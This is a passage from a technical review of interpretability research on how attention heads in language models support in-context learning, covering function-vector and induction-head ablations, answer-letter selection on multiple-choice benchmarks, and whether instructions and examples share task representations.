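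Much of the damage that Crosbie and Shutova attributed to induction heads may therefore have come from heads that were also function-vector heads. This is an inference from other models, since Yin and Steinhardt tested neither Llama-3-8B nor InternLM2-20B. The attention-blocking experiment doesn't show which heads were responsible either, because it blocked attention to the answers in the examples, and function-vector heads mainly attend to those same tokens. However, induction heads may themselves help the model notice that the letters in X H X H repeat, and few of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require anything similar.

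Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they used a broader measure of in-context learning, which compares a model's predictions late in a text with those early in it. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads only at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

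All of this evidence comes from short tasks, since 37 of the 45 are from Todd and colleagues and four more are variants of those. Testing on held-out tasks shows that the heads aren't specific to the tasks used to identify them, although a random split can easily put similar tasks, such as English–French and English–German translation, on opposite sides. It doesn't show that the heads matter for a legal scenario in MMLU or a ball-swapping puzzle in BBH. An MMLU question also states its own task, and different heads may carry a task given as an instruction.

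### Later ablations on short tasks

The main finding has held up in newly trained models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a grown model, which began training with four layers and gained more by duplicating them, and a looped model, which passes its activity through the same block of layers twice. The researchers repeated the ablations, with exclusion, on 19 few-shot tasks. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads. However, removing larger numbers of induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head depends partly on how a model was built.

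Kapl and colleagues scored the intact models on MMLU and GSM8K, but they report ablations only on the few-shot tasks and ordinary text. Their ordinary model got 39% on MMLU, 14 points above chance, which would have left some room to detect an effect of removing heads.

Another result makes it harder to predict how function-vector heads would affect performance on a benchmark. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on labelling pairs of digits A or B according to a hidden rule, for example A if the digits add up to more than 7. Wang picked out candidate function-vector heads by how strongly their contribution depended on the labels in the examples. Some of these heads raise the probability of the right label and others lower it. Removing the heads that lower it increased accuracy in all six combinations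 of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, though the models were not good at these tasks (one went from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%).

In the smallest model, on one kind of rule, removing the helpful heads weakened the model's preference for the right label, removing the harmful heads strengthened it by a similar amount, and removing both left it almost unchanged. An experimenter who removed all the candidates together and looked only at this average preference would have concluded that they don't matter. One group of heads also changed roles between tasks, working against the right answer on the digit rules but supporting it on antonyms. If a head can switch from harmful to helpful between two short tasks, its role on a short task is weak evidence about its role on MMLU.

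### A study with MMLU and BBH alongside short tasks

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, come closer to the question because they tested the same models on both kinds of task. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text alone. For others, they mixed in strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy, a pattern that encourages induction. Of two further versions, one used reversed copies and the other used both forward and reversed copies. About half of the training texts came with such a string at first, and the share fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

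They then tested every model on 14 standard benchmarks, including MMLU, BBH and GSM8K, and on 19 of the short tasks from Todd and colleagues. Finally, they removed the strongest induction heads, taking the top 2% of heads in each layer and at least one per layer, and repeated the short tasks. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this removed 30 of 720 heads, or about 4%. The last two columns give the change in the short-task score relative to the intact model.

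| Training of the 1B model | 14 benchmarks | 19 short tasks | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 24.2% | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With copied strings | 23.9% | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed strings | 23.6% | 14.7% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | 24.3% | 14.9% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The benchmark averages are nearly identical, but the ordinary model scores clearly higher on the short tasks. It also depends most on its induction heads. Removing them lowered its short-task score from 20.0% to about 16%.

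The copied strings were meant to strengthen induction heads, but they did so only in the smaller models, where induction appeared in earlier layers and in slightly more heads. At 1 billion parameters, the largest size, the ordinary model had the stronger induction heads. Sabry and Belz counted 12 heads with some induction in that model and six in the one trained on copied strings. The ordinary model also scored better on the short tasks, but the two models' benchmark scores were not visibly different.

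Sabry and Belz did not test whether removing these heads changes performance on MMLU or BBH. They ran the ablations only on the short tasks, and their benchmark comparison is between models with different training. They hypothesise that the heads may matter less on the benchmarks, because many of these depend on knowledge, which larger models may get from their multilayer perceptrons instead of from a small set of copying heads.

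### A floor effect

The more likely explanation is that the models were too weak for the benchmarks to register a difference. The ordinary 1-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 27.7% | 25% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 21.2% | 20% |
| MathQA | 20.5% | 20% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 49.8% | 50% |
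| GSM8K | 1.7% | about 0% |
| BBH with chain of thought | 2.8% | depends on the task |

Ten of the 14 benchmarks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no. Guessing on those ten and scoring zero on the other four would give an average of about 22.5%. The ordinary model averaged 24.2%, so it did less than two points better than guessing.

The benchmark average also changed little in the study's other comparisons. Going from 0.13 to 1 billion parameters raised the ordinary model's short-task score from 5.3% to 20.0%, but its benchmark average only from 22.7% to 24.2%. Cutting the number of examples to one halved the 1-billion-parameter model's short-task score, to 9.8%, but left its benchmark average almost unchanged at 24.3%. If making the model almost eight times larger or removing most of its examples hardly affects the average, changing a few heads could not be expected to affect it either.

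The BBH scores are the least informative. Many BBH questions have only two possible answers, so a score below 5% suggests that the models mostly failed to write an answer in the expected form. The ranking also changes with the number of examples. With three examples, the model trained on both kinds of string scored 4.2% and the one trained on copied strings 1.2%, but with one example they scored 2.8% and 4.3%. LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, is slightly more informative because its scores are higher. The ordinary model was slightly ahead on it, at 13.2% against 12.0–12.2%, perhaps only because it had trained on more natural text.

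Running the missing ablation on these models wouldn't have helped much, because the ordinary model scores only 2.7 points above chance on MMLU. The same problem probably affects most of the models Yin and Steinhardt used, since even the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to chance on MMLU. Newer small models, such as those in Vollmer's evaluation, are much better suited to the test.

A floor effect doesn't show that the heads do matter on benchmarks. It means that the results of Sabry and Belz fit both possibilities.

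### Removing other heads from more capable models

Some heads found on a short task also matter on a longer one. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters for heads that particular skills depend on. They switched off random subsets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate how much each head contributes. About 100 measurements were enough. They then set the outputs of the top five heads to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, they searched once on short sums and once on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, and measured how zeroing each set of heads affected accuracy on both tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

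| Where they found the heads | Short sums | GSM8K | Average of four general benchmarks, including MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sums | −67.2 | −37.2 | −0.2 |
| GSM8K | −60.2 | −40.6 | −1.0 |

Removing five heads found on short sums did almost as much damage on GSM8K as removing five heads found on GSM8K itself. This is good evidence that a result from a short task can carry over to a multi-step benchmark in a capable model. It is weaker evidence about task representations, because Bair and colleagues selected heads by how much worse the model performs without them, and never tested whether the heads' output can make the model perform a task. Two of the heads account for most of the damage, and removing only these two lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points. Earlier research had found that one attends mostly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. They seem to retrieve the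 numbers for a calculation, and GSM8K problems contain many calculations. Function-vector heads would carry over in the same way only if solving the benchmark's problems requires what those heads supply.

In the same study, removing a single head from Llama 3.2 1B or 3B lowered MMLU accuracy to about chance but left scores on three other general benchmarks almost unchanged. The researchers suspect that this head handles the format of knowledge-based multiple-choice questions, and they found no equivalent in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing heads that recognise option labels or choose among them could therefore greatly reduce MMLU accuracy, even if those heads represent nothing about the subject of the question.

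An ablation's effect can also differ greatly between benchmarks. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by their causal effect, much as Todd and colleagues did, and identifies heads with three different roles in logical reasoning. Removing all three groups reduced reasoning ability to almost nothing in every model tested, but did considerably less damage on MMLU. Testing on MMLU alone would have made these heads look much less important than they are, so an ablation of function-vector heads would have to cover BBH separately.

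Large drops also need careful controls, because some heads are necessary for almost everything. Bair and colleagues found a head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered scores by 81 points on maths and 38 on the general benchmarks. Without it, the model often repeated one sentence endlessly on GSM8K and gave every option a very low probability on multiple-choice questions.

One or two random heads are too few for a reliable comparison. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one head cut GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in another. But in the second model, removing one of only three randomly chosen early heads lowered accuracy by 45 points. The paper draws no conclusion from the experiment. It recommends comparing the target head with 10 to 20 random heads from each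 range of layers and recording how often the model still produces an answer in the right format.

The format matters most when the model reasons in writing, as it usually does on GSM8K and often on BBH. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), removing selected heads generally lowered accuracy on maths problems more than removing the same number of random ones. Sometimes the model got the arithmetic wrong. In other cases it mixed names and numbers from the worked example into the new problem, or kept reasoning and never reached the words "The answer is". All count as errors in the accuracy score, although a model that never states its answer may still have been using the right method.

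## What do attention heads contribute when a model answers multiple-choice questions?

To answer an MMLU question correctly, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce that option's letter. Weaker models often fail at the second step, and several research groups have found attention heads that specialise in it. Removing heads from a model or adding a vector to it may therefore change how well it produces the letter for its chosen option without changing its knowledge.

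### The "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this step in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. The researchers first tested three sizes of the model on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, and scored each size by the letter of the right option and by its text.

| Chinchilla size | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
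|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores seven points above chance on the answer text, so it has some of the required knowledge, but it can't select the corresponding letter. To check this, the researchers wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options corresponds to the word fragment "concent", with "concent" itself among the options. Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones divided their probability evenly among A, B, C and D, so they identified the valid letters but not the correct one.

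Lieberum and colleagues then looked for the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model that determine which letter it answers with. They used zero-shot prompts from six MMLU subjects on which the model did well. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could calculate each component's direct contribution to a logit separately. They took each component's contribution to the right letter's logit and subtracted its average contribution to the logits of all four letters. A component that raises A to D equally gets zero, so the search leaves out components that only make the model more likely to answer with a letter.

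The model has 5,120 attention heads and 80 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), but 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from one prompt into another with a different right answer, the model mostly gave the answer letter from the first prompt.

Some of the 32 were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. They rely on heads in earlier layers, called content gatherers, which attend to the end of the right option's text and bring information from there to the last position. The correct-letter heads use this information to find the matching letter. Other heads among the 32 attended to all four letters about equally, or always to the same letter.

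A correct-letter head could work by position (attend to the second item in the list) or by identity (attend to "B"). Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions of each head's queries and keys, the vectors that determine where it attends, were enough to reproduce its effect on ordinary questions. When they replaced the labels with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions closed only a third to a half of the gap in loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the right label. When they used the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing, and the intact model also did badly. Changing the punctuation between options, or deleting the sentence that introduces the questions, made no real difference. The heads therefore seem to use both position and identity.

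The researchers could not explain why nearly all 45 components appeared to work against the right answer when it was B. They also did not examine how the model knows the answer, and they did not know how the content gatherers find the right option.

### How newer models choose a letter

Much smaller models can now do what Chinchilla 7B could not. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Lieberum and colleagues had suspected that Chinchilla needed its size only because multiple-choice questions were rare in its training data.

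Wiegreffe and colleagues used MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and trivial questions about colours. One states that corn is yellow and then asks what colour corn is. Every model answered perfectly when it could reply with the name of the colour, so any mistakes on the multiple-choice version came from the format. Many models also got nearly all the colour questions right in that version, but did much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag. Their mistakes on those benchmarks therefore came mostly from the difficulty of the questions.

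The researchers also tested Olmo 7B at different points in training. Between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of about 652,000, its accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to near 100%, although it still did poorly on the harder datasets. This is good evidence that a model can learn to name the right letter well before it has the knowledge that MMLU requires.

To find where a model chooses its answer, Wiegreffe and colleagues took a question whose right answer was A, moved that answer to B, and copied the model's activity at the last position from one version into the other. In Olmo, copying layer 24 of 32 was enough to switch the letter the model chose, and on HellaSwag a single attention head in that layer accounted for the effect. Later layers raised the chosen letter's probability. The multilayer perceptrons mostly raised the probabilities of all four letters together, while attention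 heads raised one letter's probability above the others. Largely the same layers mattered for the colour questions and the benchmarks.

When the options had the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. Olmo switched to the right labels only at layer 29, and Qwen only at layer 23. Llama did not show this pattern.

Other work suggests that heads in the middle layers sometimes choose better than the whole model does. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, read an answer directly from a single head. They compared the head's query at the last position with its key at the line break after each option, and took the best match as the head's choice. They selected the best head for each dataset on 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. These are some of their zero-shot results:

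| Model | MMLU, model's answer | MMLU, best head | HellaSwag, model's answer | HellaSwag, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3% | 61.0% | 33.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 62.5% | 39.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.3% | 74.5% | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.9% | 75.9% | 69.5% | 85.2% |

On HellaSwag, three of these models internally identified many right answers that they did not output. The gains on MMLU are only a few points, and Llama 3 70B's own answers were slightly more accurate than its best head's on both datasets. A few-shot prompt recovered part of the lost accuracy, and Tulchinskii and colleagues attribute this improvement to the examples showing the format.

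In Llama 3.1 8B, setting the output of every attention head whose own choices beat chance to zero reduced accuracy to nearly chance. Because the experiment removed all of these heads, it doesn't show that a few of them are indispensable.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found that the attention heads with the most influence on a model's choice copy whichever option they attend to. They tested this on questions that could be answered from a longer context but not a shorter one. Copying the output of one head from the longer prompt into the shorter one changed the answer from "cannot be determined" to the right option in 44.6% of 500 cases in Llama 3 8B and 47.4% in Gemma 3 12B, but in only 6% in Qwen3 4B. Like Chinchilla's content gatherers, these heads attend to the end of an option's text, and other components must determine which option that is. The researchers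 traced part of this influence to earlier heads that attend to keywords in the context.

Option labels also affect the choice, even in models that answer questions about images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared sets of labels and found that copying heads favoured one label more clearly in the sets on which the model was more accurate.

### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

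The smaller Chinchilla models recognised the possible answers but could not choose between them. The same distinction applies to any task with a fixed set of labels. For a film review, the model has to recognise from the examples that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", then choose the one that fits the review. In 2023, Pan and colleagues named these two parts of in-context learning "task recognition" and "task learning". "Label recognition" and "label choice" are clearer names here, because recognising a set of labels involves much less than representing a task.

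Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads responsible for each part. Every token has an output vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream (ignoring a normalisation step). Write $a$ for a head's output at the last position, $w_y$ for the output vector of label $y$, and $y^*$ for the right label. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the vectors of all the labels, which keeps only the part of $a$ that lies in that space. The two scores are

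$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a \rVert$$

$$\text{choice} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_y)}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

The recognition score is the size of the head's output within the label space. The choice score measures how much that part of the output favours the correct label over the others.

Suppose the right label is "positive", the only other label is "negative", and the model might also continue with an ordinary word such as "movie". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the three output vectors be perpendicular and of length one. Two invented heads make these contributions to the logits:

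| | "positive" | "negative" | "movie" | Recognition score | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4.24 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Both together | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | | |

With both heads, the model outputs "positive". Without head 1, it outputs "movie", which isn't a label. If head 2 is removed instead, the model always outputs a label but picks which one at random.

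A high choice score doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect. If head 2's output were a hundred times smaller, its choice score would still be 1.41. A head that contributed −3 to both labels would have the same recognition score as head 1, even though it would push the model away from those labels.

One of Yang and colleagues' two criticisms of the method of Lieberum and colleagues is that it depends on the exact label words. This hardly matters for A to D, but it does for sentiment, where "favourable" would do as well as "positive". They tested this by finding recognition heads with one pair of words, then removing those heads while the model processed prompts that used the other pair. In five of six models, removing the heads found with their own score had a larger effect than removing those found with the older kind of score.

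Their other criticism is that the older method ignores competition between labels. In the example, head 1 adds 3 to the right label and head 2 adds only 0.5, so a ranking by this number would put head 1 first, although it favours neither label. But Lieberum and colleagues did not rank components by this number. They subtracted the average over the four letters, and

$$a \cdot w_{y^*} - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{y} a \cdot w_y \;=\; \tfrac{3}{4}\,\operatorname{mean}_{y \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_y)$$

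This is the top half of the new choice score, apart from a scaling factor. The comparison by Yang and colleagues therefore shows a weakness in the raw measure, not in the version used on Chinchilla.

### Removing and adding the two kinds of head

Yang and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, mainly on seven classification datasets. Most inputs are one or two sentences long, and the tasks include judging the sentiment of a review, sorting questions by type, and deciding whether one statement follows from another. The datasets have two to six labels each, and random guessing would score about 40% on average. Each prompt had eight examples.

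In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads (about 30 heads) cut the share of answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the same number of choice heads cut accuracy by about 30% but the share of labels by only about 10%. The model still usually gave one of the permitted answers, but it chose the wrong one more often.

In a second test, the researchers scrambled the characters of the example texts, replaced the label words with digits, or swapped the labels so that positive reviews were labelled negative.

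| Examples in the prompt | Recognition heads removed | Choice heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | accuracy collapses | accuracy drops |
| Scrambled texts | accuracy collapses | little change |
| Digits as labels | little change | accuracy drops |
| Swapped labels | accuracy falls close to zero | accuracy rises |

This pattern is hard to explain unless the two sets of heads have different functions. Scrambled texts give the model no information about which label fits, so removing the choice heads does not hurt performance. When the labels are swapped, these heads apparently help the model follow the wrong pairing, and it performs better without them.

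Recognition heads attend mostly to the labels in the examples, while choice heads attend more to the new input. Recognition heads are also much more alike across tasks. In the Llama models, removing the recognition heads found on film reviews cut accuracy almost to zero on two datasets whose labels are words such as "true" and "false". With a prompt that combined two short tasks ("France, big → Paris, small"), the recognition scores of all heads for capitals and for antonyms had a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.30 for the choice scores.

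Induction heads overlap strongly with recognition heads, and removing either kind had similar effects. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that induction heads matter mainly for recognising the labels. If so, when Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads, some of the damage may have been to the model's ability to recognise the permitted answers rather than its ability to learn the rule. Their results don't separate these two kinds of error.

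Function-vector heads may do more than recognise labels. Yang and colleagues compared their heads with induction heads, not with function-vector heads. A head that only supplied the set of labels would also score low on Todd and colleagues' causal test, because the test's shuffled examples already contain the labels. But the country–capital vector's general push towards capital cities suggests that the function vector as a whole may carry the set of labels along with the rule.

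In the opposite experiment, Yang and colleagues summed the average outputs of the top recognition heads and added the result halfway through the model as it processed a zero-shot prompt. This raised accuracy to about the few-shot level. A vector from the choice heads helped much less, except in the two Qwen models, where both vectors helped about equally. The Qwen models' zero-shot accuracy was above 20%, considerably higher than the other models', so the recognition vector had fewer errors to correct.

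An accuracy of 20% is far below the 40% that guessing among the labels would give, so without examples the models usually didn't give a label at all. They could judge the sentiment of a review, and the recognition vector made them express that judgement in the expected word. High recovery on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the vector carries the rule for choosing a label.

### When there is no fixed set of labels

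Yang and colleagues also tried the two kinds of vector on free-form answers. They asked models for a positive or negative film review of up to 30 words, and a GPT model rated from 0 to 10 whether each result was a review with the right sentiment. The vector from the choice heads did better than the one from the recognition heads, both on this task and on book reviews with a much wider range of sentiments. These results suggest that restoring a set of labels helps only when the answer has to come from such a set.

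The film-review experiment is only a limited test of open-ended writing. A review has no single right first word, so the researchers calculated both scores from the tokens "positive" and "negative". The instruction already stated the sentiment, and ChatGPT had written the example reviews. Yi-34B's film reviews received lower ratings with steering than without it. The two Qwen models wrote better film reviews without examples than with them, so their few-shot performance isn't a good upper bound.

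### How an MMLU score can rise without better answers

The correct-letter heads show why a vector averaged over MMLU prompts might contain little beyond the requirement to pick a letter. Such a head raises A on some questions and B, C or D on others. If the right answers are evenly spread, its average output raises all four letters about equally and no longer distinguishes the right option. Adding this average to a new prompt could restore the model's tendency to answer with a letter, but it can't supply the fact the question asks about.

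Whether this improves the score depends on how the researcher marks the answers. If the model has to write its answer, the score is a product:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of answers that are letters} \times \text{accuracy among those answers}$$

If a model gives a letter on half of the questions and is right on 70% of those, it scores 35%. A vector that makes it always give a letter could raise the score to 70% without making it better at choosing between the options, provided the other questions are no harder. MMLU is usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the four letters, so raising all four logits by the same amount would leave their order, and therefore the score, unchanged.

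Wiegreffe and colleagues saw this difference with ordinary examples. With three examples in the prompt, Olmo 7B Instruct gave almost all of its probability to the letter it chose. Without examples, it gave a substantial share to other tokens, but its accuracy was similar when only the four letters were compared. The examples mainly made the model more likely to answer in the right form.

Many models prefer certain answer letters, so a fixed vector could still raise a score based on letter probabilities by correcting this bias. Reducing the preference for an overused letter by the same amount on every question would improve accuracy without adding any knowledge. Tulchinskii and colleagues tried a standard correction of this kind, which estimates the model's preference for each letter from a small sample. In Llama 3.1 8B, it closed part of the zero-shot gap between the model and its best head.

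They also used a stricter measure that helps to expose a model's preferences for certain letters or positions. It counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly both before and after the options are reordered. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's zero-shot score was 59.1% on the ordinary measure and 48.6% on the stricter one. If an added vector raised the ordinary score but not the stricter one, it would probably be changing those preferences.

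Researchers found that the label set matters before they knew which heads were involved. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) compared examples labelled at random from the correct label set with examples labelled with random English words. In models that predict the label from the input, performance was 5 to 16 percentage points lower with the random words, even though the random labels gave no more information about which label goes with which input. The effect also appeared on multiple-choice tasks where the options differ from question to question.

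*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) turns the distinction into a way of accounting for the gain from examples. It sorts each answer by whether it belongs to the set of labels and, if so, whether it has the required format. Applied to MMLU, "Lima" might be outside the set, "I would go for the second one" might be inside it but in the wrong format, and "B" would satisfy both conditions. The gain from better choices counts only questions on which the model gave a well-formed label both with and without the examples:

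$$\text{gain from better choices} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong} \to \text{right}} - n_{\text{right} \to \text{wrong}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of questions. Examples mainly changed answers that were outside the set, or in the wrong format, into well-formed labels. The same accounting would work for an added vector, with the zero-shot answers as the starting point. A vector that represented how to solve the questions should increase this last quantity.

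BIG-Bench Hard needs the same check on each task, because the answer labels differ between tasks. Removing heads that recognise option letters, or words such as "True" and "False", could lower scores on many otherwise unrelated tasks. The word-sorting task would be a useful comparison because it has no small set of labels to recognise.

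## Is the task represented the same way when it is given as an instruction?

Benchmark questions usually come with an instruction. The standard MMLU prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about a subject, BBH prompts start with a short description of the task, and many evaluations give no examples. Function vectors mostly come from prompts with examples and no instruction. Using them to explain benchmark performance assumes that a model represents a task the same way whether the prompt gives instructions or examples, which is doubtful even for naming capitals.

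### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the method of Todd and colleagues to prompts such as "Map a country to its capital city", followed by a country. They gave Llama 3.1 405B examples of each task and had it write many instructions, some short and some longer. For each task and each model studied, they kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy. They then averaged each head's output over correctly answered prompts, as in the original method.

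To score the heads, they also needed prompts without any information about the task. Todd and colleagues had shuffled the answers in the examples, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced it with a text of about the same length that the model finds about equally probable. They tried three kinds:

| Replacement | Source | Example, in place of "Create an opposing term" |
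|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | the model, matching the probability of each original token | "Success bearings line example" |
| Real text | the start of a Wikipedia passage | "Based in Toledo ," |
| Wrong instruction | another task | "Provide the plural version" |

The three kinds of replacement remove slightly different information. A wrong instruction still indicates that there is a task to do, unlike random tokens. A head that helps only when random tokens replace the instruction might therefore represent "follow an instruction" rather than "give the opposite". However, all three kinds produced similar lists of top heads, and Davidson and colleagues averaged over them.

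They tested 12 models on 50 of Todd and colleagues' short datasets. Eight were Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, of which four were base models and four were trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The other four were versions of OLMo 2 7B from successive stages of training. The table shows the four models they studied most closely, with no vector added. "Shared heads" is the number of top 20 heads for examples that were also among the top 20 for instructions.

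| Model | Bare query | With instruction | With ten examples | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.3% | 71.1% | 75.3% | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 10.7% | 83.3% | 79.0% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 76.7% | 82.1% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.7% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 4 |

The models did about as well with an instruction as with ten examples, so poor performance on one kind of prompt doesn't explain why the heads differ.

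### Mostly different heads

In the best models, adding a function vector derived from instructions raised average accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. For the two Instruct models in the table, reaching 50% would take a little over half of the improvement that the instruction itself brings. The vectors did much less in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Davidson and colleagues added every vector about a third of the way through each model, but in this base model instruction vectors worked best almost halfway through.

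Davidson and colleagues tested vectors from instructions and vectors from examples in each other's settings, and both did worse there. The drop was larger for instruction vectors, which performed poorly in prompts with shuffled examples.

An overlap of four or seven heads is far more than chance would produce. Two unrelated lists of 20 heads would share less than one on average, since these models have 672 or 1,024 heads. But most of the heads in each list are specific to one kind of prompt.

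Instructions also seem to spread their effect over more heads. In the four models above, the top ten heads for examples raised the probability of the right answer 2.7 to 6.5 times as much, on average, as the top ten for instructions. Among the top 100, the ratio was only 1.8 to 3.4. The median head, which does almost nothing in either case, had two to six times as much effect with instructions. So removing 20 heads would probably remove less of the task information from an instructed prompt than from a few-shot one, even if the researcher picked the right 20.

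Adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone in three of the four models. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the two carry different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes did about as well as adding both, or better, so some of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector. When they chose the best layer for each model, doubling a vector matched adding both less often. The two vectors may therefore still complement each other, though it is unclear how much.

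### Swapping heads and activity

A function vector depends on which heads the researcher selects and on the prompts over which their outputs are averaged. Davidson and colleagues separated the two by selecting heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs over the other. For task $t$, let $\mathcal{A}_I$ be the top heads for instructions, $\mathcal{A}_E$ the top heads for examples, and $\bar a^{\,t,I}_{\ell j}$ and $\bar a^{\,t,E}_{\ell j}$ a head's average output on each kind of prompt. The mixed vectors are

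$$v_t^{IE} = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}_I} \bar a^{\,t,E}_{\ell j} \qquad\qquad v_t^{EI} = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}_E} \bar a^{\,t,I}_{\ell j}$$

Both mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones. The first, with instruction heads and example activity, usually lost less accuracy than the second, except in base models tested on shuffled examples. If both kinds of prompt used the same mechanism, all these vectors should work about equally well. Vectors from the least important heads had no effect, so not just any 20 heads would produce the mixed vectors' partial success.

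Davidson and colleagues conclude that a model reading an instruction relies on heads that also play a minor role when it learns from examples, whereas the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions. They suggest that learning from examples is the more basic ability. As support, they report how much each set of heads raises the probability of the right answer on each kind of prompt (average per head, in percentage points):

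| Model | Example heads, example prompts | Instruction heads, example prompts | Instruction heads, instructed prompts | Example heads, instructed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

Instruction heads have a larger effect on example prompts than example heads have on instructed prompts, but the strongest heads have much larger effects on example prompts in general. Relative to the best heads for the same kind of prompt, example heads do better, achieving 28–50% of the possible effect on instructed prompts, compared with 16–25% for instruction heads on example prompts. The mixed vectors don't show which mechanism is more basic either, because they differ in both their heads and their activity. The first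 may do better only because activity from examples carries a stronger signal. The experiment is good evidence that the two mechanisms only partly overlap, but weak evidence that one of them is more basic.

### The effect of training

Instruction vectors worked better in models with further training. In the OLMo models, they became more effective after training on example responses and again after preference tuning, which trains a model to favour some responses over others, but the final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. Yet the base OLMo model already followed the instructions well, with 82.4% accuracy against 83.6% for the final model. A model can therefore understand a task even when its instruction vector is weak. The relevant activity may be spread over too many heads, or take a form that the method doesn't capture.

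Davidson and colleagues also took instruction vectors from the further-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. This substantially improved three base models, though not the Llama 3.2 ones. The base models could evidently use a signal that they did not produce in the same form. This matters for benchmark studies because some, such as Vollmer's, use base models and others use chat models, and the two may process the same instruction differently.

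### Other evidence that the mechanisms differ

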